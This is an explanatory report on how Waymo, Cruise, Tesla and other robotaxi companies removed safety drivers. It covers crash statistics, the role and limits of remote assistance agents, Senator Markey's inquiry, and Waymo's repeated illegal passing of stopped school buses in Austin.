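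The calculation leaves out the rare fatal crash, which is the main reason to have a safety driver. Waymo's cars did not strike a pedestrian or cyclist in reality or in simulation, so the Phoenix data cannot be used to estimate how often its drivers would have prevented a death like Herzberg's. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, using a private model of how people react that gives each person a single fixed response. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. Under a different model, some of the 27 contacts could have been near misses. The results also do not carry over to other companies, whose software and supervision may be worse.

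Disengagement reports are weaker evidence. California has required companies testing there to report how often their automated systems disengage, under a narrower definition than the one Waymo used in Phoenix. But the number of takeovers doesn't measure how many crashes drivers prevented, as Waymo's 99.9% figure shows. Cautious drivers push the number up, and it can fall because the software has improved or because drivers have stopped paying attention.

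### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an observer in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. It estimated from Tesla's published mileage that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles, nearly all with a safety monitor on board.

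That is one crash every 57,000 miles. With a safety driver, Waymo's cars in Phoenix had one contact every 321,000 miles, even though Waymo counted even the slightest touch. One would expect this gap if a monitor without a steering wheel prevents fewer crashes than a safety driver. But Tesla's software may also have been worse, and Austin's streets may be harder than Phoenix's suburbs, so we can't tell from these figures how much the monitor's limited controls mattered.

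Tesla has since removed the monitors from some cars, and claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" by July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla may not count minor crashes as "notable".

Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla had put drivers in the cars for the riskier driving, so these crashes don't show that the drivers made the cars more dangerous. Any comparison of crashes with and without a safety driver has to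 allow for that difference in risk.

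## How did Waymo, Cruise and Tesla take the driver out?

Waymo, Cruise and Tesla each started by leaving the driver's seat empty while an employee rode in the back or in the front passenger seat. They later removed that employee too. Around Phoenix, Waymo took three years to go from an empty driver's seat to rides for the general public. Tesla took little more than a month to go from empty test cars to its first public rides without an employee on board.

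The companies use different names for the same things. Waymo calls its safety drivers test drivers, vehicle operators or autonomous specialists, and it calls driverless operation "rider-only" or "fully autonomous". Tesla calls driverless operation "unsupervised".

### Waymo in Arizona

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small Google car with nobody in the driver's seat. The car had a top speed of 25 mph, according to Waymo (2020). The ride was a demonstration, and the company kept test drivers in its other cars on public roads for another two years.

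Waymo began regular tests without safety drivers on 19 October 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, according to Krisher's *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (2017). An employee rode in the back seat. Arizona did not require a special permit.

Waymo (2017) gave several reasons for thinking the cars were ready. They had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads in 20 American cities since 2009. Engineers had run more than 20,000 tests of individual scenarios on a private track, and the software drove 10 million simulated miles a day. The cars also had backup steering, brakes, computers and power that could bring them to a safe stop. This evidence describes practice and equipment but doesn't show how often test drivers still had to prevent a crash, which is the most important figure when the driver is about to be removed.

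Waymo expected to invite members of the public into these cars over the next few months, but it took much longer. BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) dates the first rides without safety drivers to the summer of 2019. The passengers came from a group of a few hundred "early riders", who had signed agreements not to discuss what they saw. In 2020, between 5% and 10% of Waymo's rides were driverless.

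Waymo opened driverless rides to the public on 8 October 2020. According to its *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), its cars had by then driven 65,000 miles in Arizona with no human driver, compared with 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019 alone. Safety drivers had averted a contact about once every 200,000 miles in 2019, so 65,000 miles were far too few to show whether the cars could manage without them. Waymo therefore had to rely mainly on supervised driving and simulation.

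Waymo's framework divides the evidence into three layers. The hardware layer covers the vehicle, sensors, computers and backups. The behavioural layer covers whether the automated driving system avoids collisions, completes trips and obeys traffic rules, which Waymo checks with staged scenarios and long simulated deployments. The operations layer covers fleet support, risk management and the handling of safety concerns from the road. An internal safety board helps resolve problems and approve new activities. Waymo pointed out that there was no agreed way to judge the safety of such vehicles, so it set its own standard and decided when it had met that standard.

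When it opened, the driverless service covered 50 square miles, and Waymo planned to cover about 100 once it brought safety drivers back, according to Carscoops. It was first fitting barriers between the front and rear seats because of the pandemic. For the time being, every ride was driverless, partly because a safety driver could not safely ride with passengers.

### San Francisco and the cities after it

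Waymo repeated the sequence in San Francisco, where the streets are denser and steeper. Residents began riding as "Trusted Testers" in September 2021, with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo (2022) describes trials in heavy traffic on Masonic Avenue and among the pedestrians and road closures of Valencia Street on a Saturday night.

On 28 February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, let Waymo charge for rides with a driver on board. About a month later Waymo gave its first driverless rides in San Francisco, to employees (Wessling, 2022, *Waymo begins fully driverless robotaxi rides in SF*). The first passenger was an engineer who stopped for coffee on the way to work (Waymo, 2022, *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*).

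In *To our fellow San Franciscans* (2022), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained the decision to take the driver out. She wrote that the company had measured the system's performance against its own safety methods, but the improvements she listed were smoother braking at four-way stops, a more comfortable ride on hills and better pick-up spots. These matter to passengers but are weak evidence that the car no longer needs a driver.

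Waymo began carrying members of the public without a driver in late 2022 and could charge them from August 2023. By then it was giving more than 10,000 rides a week across San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Waymo (2023). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had recorded over 13 million test miles in California before it got the permit to charge for rides.

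Later cities took much less time. Waymo removed the specialists in Miami in November 2025 and planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) called the step "routine". In each new city, the company compares the car's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. It says it finds fewer peculiarities each time.

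In July 2026 Waymo announced that specialists would soon leave the cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with employees riding first (*From the road*, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, it began carrying public riders in three of those cities (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026).

This pace is reasonable if what the ADS has learned in one city carries over to the next, but that learning doesn't always carry over to a new kind of road. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving because its cars kept entering construction zones, and in November 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had opened them. This was its second halt on California freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

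Waymo also still employs safety drivers, and it repeats the process of removing them for each new place and vehicle. In July 2026 it was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. In August it announced that it would map streets and run tests in Germany with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

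### Waymo's fleet at the end of 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from 3,000 in February. The news site Semafor reported that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The 2026 target looks doubtful, because Waymo would have to add 4,000 cars in about ten weeks after adding 1,000 in the previous eight months.

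Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg has estimated it. The table uses the figures in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, with areas converted to square miles and rounded.

| Area, September 2026 | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | about 120 or more |
| Phoenix | over 500 | about 350 or more |
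| Austin | over 300 | about 150 or more |
| Atlanta | over 200 | about 100 or more |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 58 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | about 60 or more |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |

The cars in the table add up to at least 3,600, which fits the total of about 4,000. The Phoenix service area is now about seven times as large as the one that opened in 2020. In late October Waymo announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Its Las Vegas service covered only 24 square miles but included the airport.

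Counts of Waymo's markets differ. Waymo counted 14 cities in September, before it opened in Las Vegas. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and Potter reported 15 metropolitan areas.

Driverless rides are concentrated in California. The state had 1.53 million in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

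### Cruise

Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco. In 2017 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the company, argued that a minute of testing there was worth about an hour in the suburbs because cars met difficult situations much more often. If he was right, Cruise could expect its cars to learn faster in the city, but it would still need other evidence that they had learned enough.

In October 2020, after about two million test miles, Cruise received a permit from California's DMV to test five cars without a safety driver, at up to 30 mph. It began that December, at first with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, as Tesla did later.

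Vogt took the first ride with no staff on board in November 2021. Cruise invited the public in February 2022, and Fortune (2022) describes a handful of cars running for limited hours at night. In June 2022 the CPUC let the company charge for these rides in part of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am and at no more than 30 mph. Cruise was therefore charging for driverless rides in the city 14 months before Waymo. The limits made the driving easier, since there is less traffic at night and a car stops in a much shorter distance from 30 mph than from 40.

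On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. City officials had opposed this and wanted the companies to expand more slowly. The fire department had complained that robotaxis repeatedly got in the way of its crews.

The vote affected the companies' income more than whether their cars had drivers. Cruise could already carry passengers without a driver anywhere in the city at any hour, but it could charge only in its night-time zone. Waymo could also run without drivers but could not charge for those rides. After the vote, each extra driverless car could earn fares all day, so both companies had a stronger reason to expand.

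Cruise's expansion lasted a week. On the night of 17 August, one of its cars entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine, injuring the passenger. The fire engine was on an emergency call and was in the oncoming lane to get round traffic. Cruise said that the car had identified the risk and braked, but too late to avoid the collision.

The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, down from 100 and 300. It did not have to put safety drivers back in the remaining cars, so the measure reduced the number of cars exposed to the problem but did not change how they worked.

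The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the pedestrian crash of October 2023, and the company then stopped driverless operation everywhere. It returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It charged fares from the start. According to ArenaEV, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a switch that could stop the car at once. Texas did not require a state permit for driverless cars at the time.

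Waymo and Cruise had both carried passengers with a safety driver at the wheel before they left the driver's seat empty. Tesla began its Austin service with that seat empty. It could draw on experience from customers who already used Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, in their own cars. But those customers watched the road and took over when necessary, so their mileage is evidence of how the software performs with a driver supervising it.

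In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced tests with nobody in the car. Public rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying only "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way. By then the service had covered about 800,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor.

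*The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) reports that a passenger's video showed other Teslas with staff inside following one of these robotaxis. Musk's statement was literally true, since the monitors had left the robotaxi, but Tesla was still paying people to watch it. A following car costs more than a monitor in the passenger seat because it adds a second vehicle, and the people in it are less able to prevent a crash. It makes sense only as a temporary step, for example to learn how the robotaxi behaves when empty while keeping help close by.

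Hurd links Tesla's growing confidence to a software change. Full Self-Driving used to shut down and hand over to the driver immediately when it met certain errors, but now it keeps trying to recover by itself. On a recent drive from Los Angeles to New York, the new feature came on twice and worked both times. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs this ability. But the change reduces handovers even if the software makes as many mistakes as before, so fewer handovers are not good evidence that the car is ready.

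### What Tesla reports and what outsiders count

In July 2026, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities in two states, as Compton notes. Elluswamy argued that this record showed cameras were enough without the radar and laser sensors that Waymo also uses. By early September, Tesla's reported total was one million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

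On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that the company did not explain whether this included supervised driving. If the total excludes supervised miles, Tesla must have averaged at least 850,000 miles a week after mid-October, about one and a half times its previous best week. That is possible for a fleet growing so fast, but the total may equally include miles with a monitor on board.

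Outside observers saw the monitors disappear more gradually than Tesla's announcements suggested. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on 20 August 2026, seven months after Musk's announcement, that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

Estimates of the fleet's size vary even more:

- In late August, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*, put it at around two dozen cars.
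- In early September, Texas records showed 420 registered Tesla vehicles, of which 45 were Cybercabs, the company's new two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals (TechRadar, citing Reuters).
- In early December, Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with sightings by volunteers, listed more than 1,300 (Kothari).

These sources may be counting different things, since a registered car is not necessarily in service. Mileage provides a rough check on their counts. Tesla reported driving 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week ending 18 October (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo's fleet of 3,000 to 4,000 cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter, or roughly 1,000 to 1,300 miles per car. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 340 to 450 cars in Austin, while a fleet of two dozen would have had to drive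 about 2,600 miles per car each day.

Musk said of the Austin figures that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average of 406,000 miles a week in the city, which Lambert notes was for April to June, several months earlier. Across the country, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla, whose best week was 558,000 miles.

By December Tesla was extending its Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami on 10 December. Most of Tesla's robotaxis were in Texas and Florida, which place fewer restrictions on them than other states.

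Nevada may be next. *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026) reports that Tesla is allowed to run up to 5,000 cars around Las Vegas in its first year, and Waymo and Aviari Services up to 1,000 each. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) had earlier given Tesla's limit as 10 cars and 45 mph. The official notice is later and more reliable on the number of cars, but it also mentions operating conditions, which could include a speed limit. Tesla's 5,000 is the maximum allowed, not the number of cars on the road.

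Tesla has carried paying passengers in California since July 2025 with an employee at the wheel. EVXL reported in February 2026 that the company had logged only 562 test miles in the state since 2016. So few miles left Tesla far from getting the driverless permits that Waymo and Cruise had earned there.

### Later entrants

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, designed its car without a steering wheel or pedals, so it could not test the car with a safety driver at the wheel and then remove them. It instead used safety drivers in ordinary Toyota SUVs fitted with its sensors. It began carrying employees in its own car on California roads in February 2023, and opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to selected riders in San Francisco that November. Any difference between the two vehicles' brakes, steering or sensor positions makes the miles driven with safety drivers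 a less direct test of the car that passengers use.

Nuro, Lucid and Uber are also working together on a robotaxi. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the electric SUV and Uber designs the service. On 24 November 2026 they announced tests in the San Francisco Bay Area without a safety driver, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Employees will ride first, and the public should follow in early 2027. In January the partners had planned to open to the public a little sooner. In Houston the same cars still had safety drivers.

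The table compares the four removals for which the record is fullest.

| | Waymo, Phoenix | Waymo, San Francisco | Cruise, San Francisco | Tesla, Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test or supervised miles | 3.5 million in 20 cities by November 2017; 6.1 million in Arizona in 2019 | Over 13 million in California before the 2023 permit | About 2 million | About 800,000 with a monitor |
| Driver's seat first empty | October 2017, employee in the back | March 2022, employees as passengers | December 2020, employee in the passenger seat | June 2025, monitor in the passenger seat |
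| First outside riders without a driver or monitor | Summer 2019, selected riders; October 2020, public | Late 2022 | February 2022 | January 2026, with staffed cars following |
| First fares | 2019 for driverless rides | August 2023 for driverless rides | June 2022 for driverless rides | June 2025, with a monitor |
| Early limits | 50 square miles in 2020, including high-speed roads | Employees only at first; whole city by August 2023 | Part of the city, at night, up to 30 mph | "A few" cars in January 2026 |
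| State permit to remove the driver | Not required in 2017 | Required | Required | Not required in June 2025 |
| Company's main argument | Road miles, track tests, simulation and backup systems | Results measured against its own safety framework | Experience on difficult city streets | Record of supervised and unsupervised driving with cameras alone |
| Position in late 2026 | Over 500 cars | Over 1,200 cars across the Bay Area | Closed | 438,000 miles without a monitor in one October week |

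## What do remote staff do for a car with no driver?

Remote staff help driverless robotaxis from operations centres, often hundreds of miles away. Companies describe this job differently. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the agents who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo agent responds to a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another.

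### A Waymo request from start to finish

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the ADS sends remote staff a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more information might help, even if it could confidently carry on alone. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. More complex ones are for a path around an obstacle.

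Software passes the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. The system blocks agents from using tools they have not qualified for. The agents work at centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre fails, the others take over its requests.

The agent looks at the scene and enters an answer, which may be a single word or a suggested path. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, presumably because agents must read signals and judge gaps from images. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the ADS keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says the ADS resolves the question before the agent replies in the vast majority of cases.

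When a remote agent answers, the automated driving system (ADS) checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect, and can reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter. The car waited for the road to clear, reversed to make room, and rejoined the road when the agent suggested doing so. If the connection fails, the ADS keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

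Agents probably get less bored than safety drivers, but they have not seen what led up to each scene. Waymo assesses them on how quickly they handle requests as well as whether they answer correctly, which gives them a reason to hurry.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and spent several days at one of its centres. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. This finding supports Waymo's statement that its agents do not drive, but it doesn't show how often the agents' answers are wrong.

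### The event response team

Waymo's most experienced agents, all based in the United States, form a separate event response team. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and police, arrange towing and collect information for regulators.

Waymo aims to alert its staff to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds. But the ADS pulls the car over when it detects one, whether or not a person has confirmed it, so the quick alert does not let staff stop the car from moving. A Cruise car dragged a woman along the road while pulling over after a collision.

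In Santa Monica, California, the ADS of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked without human help, but the car hit a child who was on the way to school, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

The event response team also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. At that speed, a car takes 11 seconds to cover 10 metres. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

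### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's agents can drive the car themselves. They usually start with advice or simple commands, such as moving the car a short distance, changing its destination or restarting its systems. If nothing else works, an agent can ask for direct control. The ADS allows this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the agent can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that direct control was a last resort that avoids having to wait for someone to reach a car stuck in a bad position. Agents take requests from a queue and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

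These remote drivers have had several crashes. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help because the automated driving system would not move the car forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph with no passengers on board. Tesla's account, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists damage to the car but no injuries.

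Walford (2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*) reports a third crash, in Houston, where a remote driver steered a car on to a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. By late November 2026, the blogger Motorhead had counted five interventions by remote drivers in Tesla's crash reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

The fence, the barricade and the stump were all stationary. The speed limit probably kept the damage small, but the remote drivers still misjudged where the car was going. Signal delay is therefore unlikely to be the only weakness of remote driving. We can't estimate the overall risk from these crashes, because Tesla has not published how often its agents take control.

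### Guidance at Zoox and other companies

Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet. They give guidance only after the ADS requests it, so they can't step in on their own when they see a danger. They can then see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, see the movement the ADS is planning, and suggest a different path. When the remote staff are too busy, Zoox can offer fewer robotaxis to passengers.

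At May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles and taxis, the ADS can propose a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour, and an agent decides whether to allow it. A Motional car typically stops and sends its agent a plan to approve or change. For example, the agent might suggest two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. In both cases the agent approves a driving decision as well as supplying facts, although the ADS still carries out the manoeuvre and can reject it.

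### Why delay matters more for remote driving

The table shows what each company says its agents can do, along with the delay figures collected by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each figure is the time a signal takes to travel one way and excludes the agent's thinking time.

| Company | What an agent can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Median of 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad |
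| Tesla | Advise, send simple commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited guidance | 200 ms |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not given |

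The delay affects every steering movement a remote driver makes. At 25 mph a car travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250, so the driver is steering by a view from where the car was a few metres back.

Advice is much less sensitive to delay. If an answer normally takes five seconds, sending the request to the Philippines instead of Michigan adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, which makes no difference to a car that is standing still. The time the agent spends thinking is a bigger problem, because a traffic light can change or a pedestrian can step out before the agent answers. The ADS has to detect the change and reject the outdated answer.

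Markey's office argues that the longer delay for Waymo's overseas staff shows the risk of using distant workers. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The longer delay would be a serious objection only if the overseas agents were driving the cars.

### Hazards that prompt no request

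If an ADS misses a hazard, as in the earlier pedestrian example, it sends no request, so no agent looks at the scene. Tesla's passengers and safety monitors can also call for help, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Waymo says remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, which it leaves to the ADS.

Koopman cites two companies' robotaxis that drove into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings were not similar enough to anything in their training data. A remote agent would probably have recognised the wet concrete, but the cars did not detect that they needed help.

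Companies could program their cars to send more requests, but they would need more agents, and trips might take longer. Koopman warns that counting requests can make cars less safe if managers want the number to fall. Waymo says better software has greatly reduced its requests per mile. This may mean that the ADS can interpret more situations correctly, or that its confidence has risen without its accuracy improving. To tell which, one would need to know how often cars should have requested help but didn't.

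Agents could instead watch live video of every car, but they would find it as hard to stay alert as safety drivers do, and they would also face a signal delay.

### The agent who answered "No"

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

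The Waymo had correctly stopped, but the human agent wrongly answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo then drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved off.

Every company had assured Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. An ADS can do this when it has its own evidence, as when Waymo's sensors detected the cyclist. But in Austin the ADS had apparently requested help because it couldn't interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The same weakness may explain why a Waymo in San Francisco accepted an agent's claim that a red light was green.

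Markey's office asked whether the Austin agent lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus had been stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass it. Investigators have not yet determined why the agent made the mistake.

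### The wider series of school-bus violations

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before that, for a different reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025. It had seen a media report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta on 22 September, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

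In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release from August. The company had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new software changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do, so the system could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

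Waymo's explanation does not involve a remote agent. The automated driving system misjudged the situation by itself, and human advice can't correct this kind of mistake if the system doesn't detect a need for it.

Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

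The violations continued. In a letter published by NHTSA, Austin's school district counted 19, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, which didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December, which the delay can't explain, along with the one in January.

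By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to stop running its cars when pupils were using the buses.

A district official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people caught passing a school bus that term had not been caught again. Comparing Waymo with those people makes it look worse than it should, because the comparison treats a whole fleet as one driver, and the fleet may meet far more school buses in a term than one person does. Still, it is fair to ask why a company that can correct every car at once had not solved the problem.

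The NTSB is investigating the Austin cases, including another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. When the investigation opened, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if someone has recorded the violation.

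Even fully fixing the fault in the recall might not have prevented the January violation, because the car had stopped and sent remote staff the right question. Preventing a repeat would require more reliable answers from staff, or a rule that the car waits until it detects for itself that the signals are off.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Markey asked how often agents helped the cars, and in what proportion of sessions they changed what the car was going to do. All seven companies refused to give these figures. Markey's office thinks frequent help would undermine the companies' claims that their cars drive themselves.

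In their letters, the companies gave different reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests was "not material" to how well the ADS performs, partly because so many requests resolve themselves. May Mobility said that its rate changed constantly and that companies had no standard way of measuring it, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited concerns about security, privacy and commercial secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varied and that its lorries stayed safe even if nobody answered.

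Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but without the total number of requests, we cannot tell whether they need less help overall.

Waymo and May Mobility are right that a raw count could mislead, since a car that drives cautiously may send more requests for help than one that drives recklessly. But this doesn't justify withholding how often an agent's answer changed the car's plan, or how often the answer was wrong. Those figures would help outsiders judge how much safety depends on the agents, and let them check Waymo's statement that the ADS resolves most requests by itself.

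Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this inadequate because road rules vary by country. Waymo replies that it teaches these agents American road rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American team. Training in the relevant rules seems more important than where an agent passed a driving test, but only error rates for each centre could show whether the training works.

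The office also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance, so each company decides how much delay to accept and whom to hire. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Who is responsible for bad advice?

Koopman sees driving and assisting as two ends of a spectrum, and would count agents as drivers when their advice causes the car to move. But he does not want agents to take all the blame. He calls them "semi-disposable" and doubts that holding them responsible for every crash would make roads safer, especially if they live in another country. Like a safety driver, an agent could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a crash despite having even less control over the car than a safety driver has.

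The industry says that the ADS makes every driving decision. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies, took the same view in its 2023 best practice for remote assistance. Aurora led the work on the document's definitions. Motional told Markey that its ADS "retains full responsibility" for judging road conditions and manoeuvring safely.

If that is true, the company should answer for the Austin violation even though its agent made the mistake, because its ADS accepted the wrong answer and drove on. Koopman and the industry should therefore be able to agree that the company is responsible when a car follows bad advice. Their disagreement matters more for how regulators treat the agents. The case for public standards on agents' licences, training and working hours is strong if they share in the driving and weaker if they only advise, though the pupils boarding the bus in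 Austin were relying on the agent's answer either way.

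## How many cars can one remote agent support?

A request for help is useful only if an agent is free to answer it. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent. Each week the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, which comes to about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent worked. The 70 include the event response team, so fewer than 70 agents were answering routine requests.

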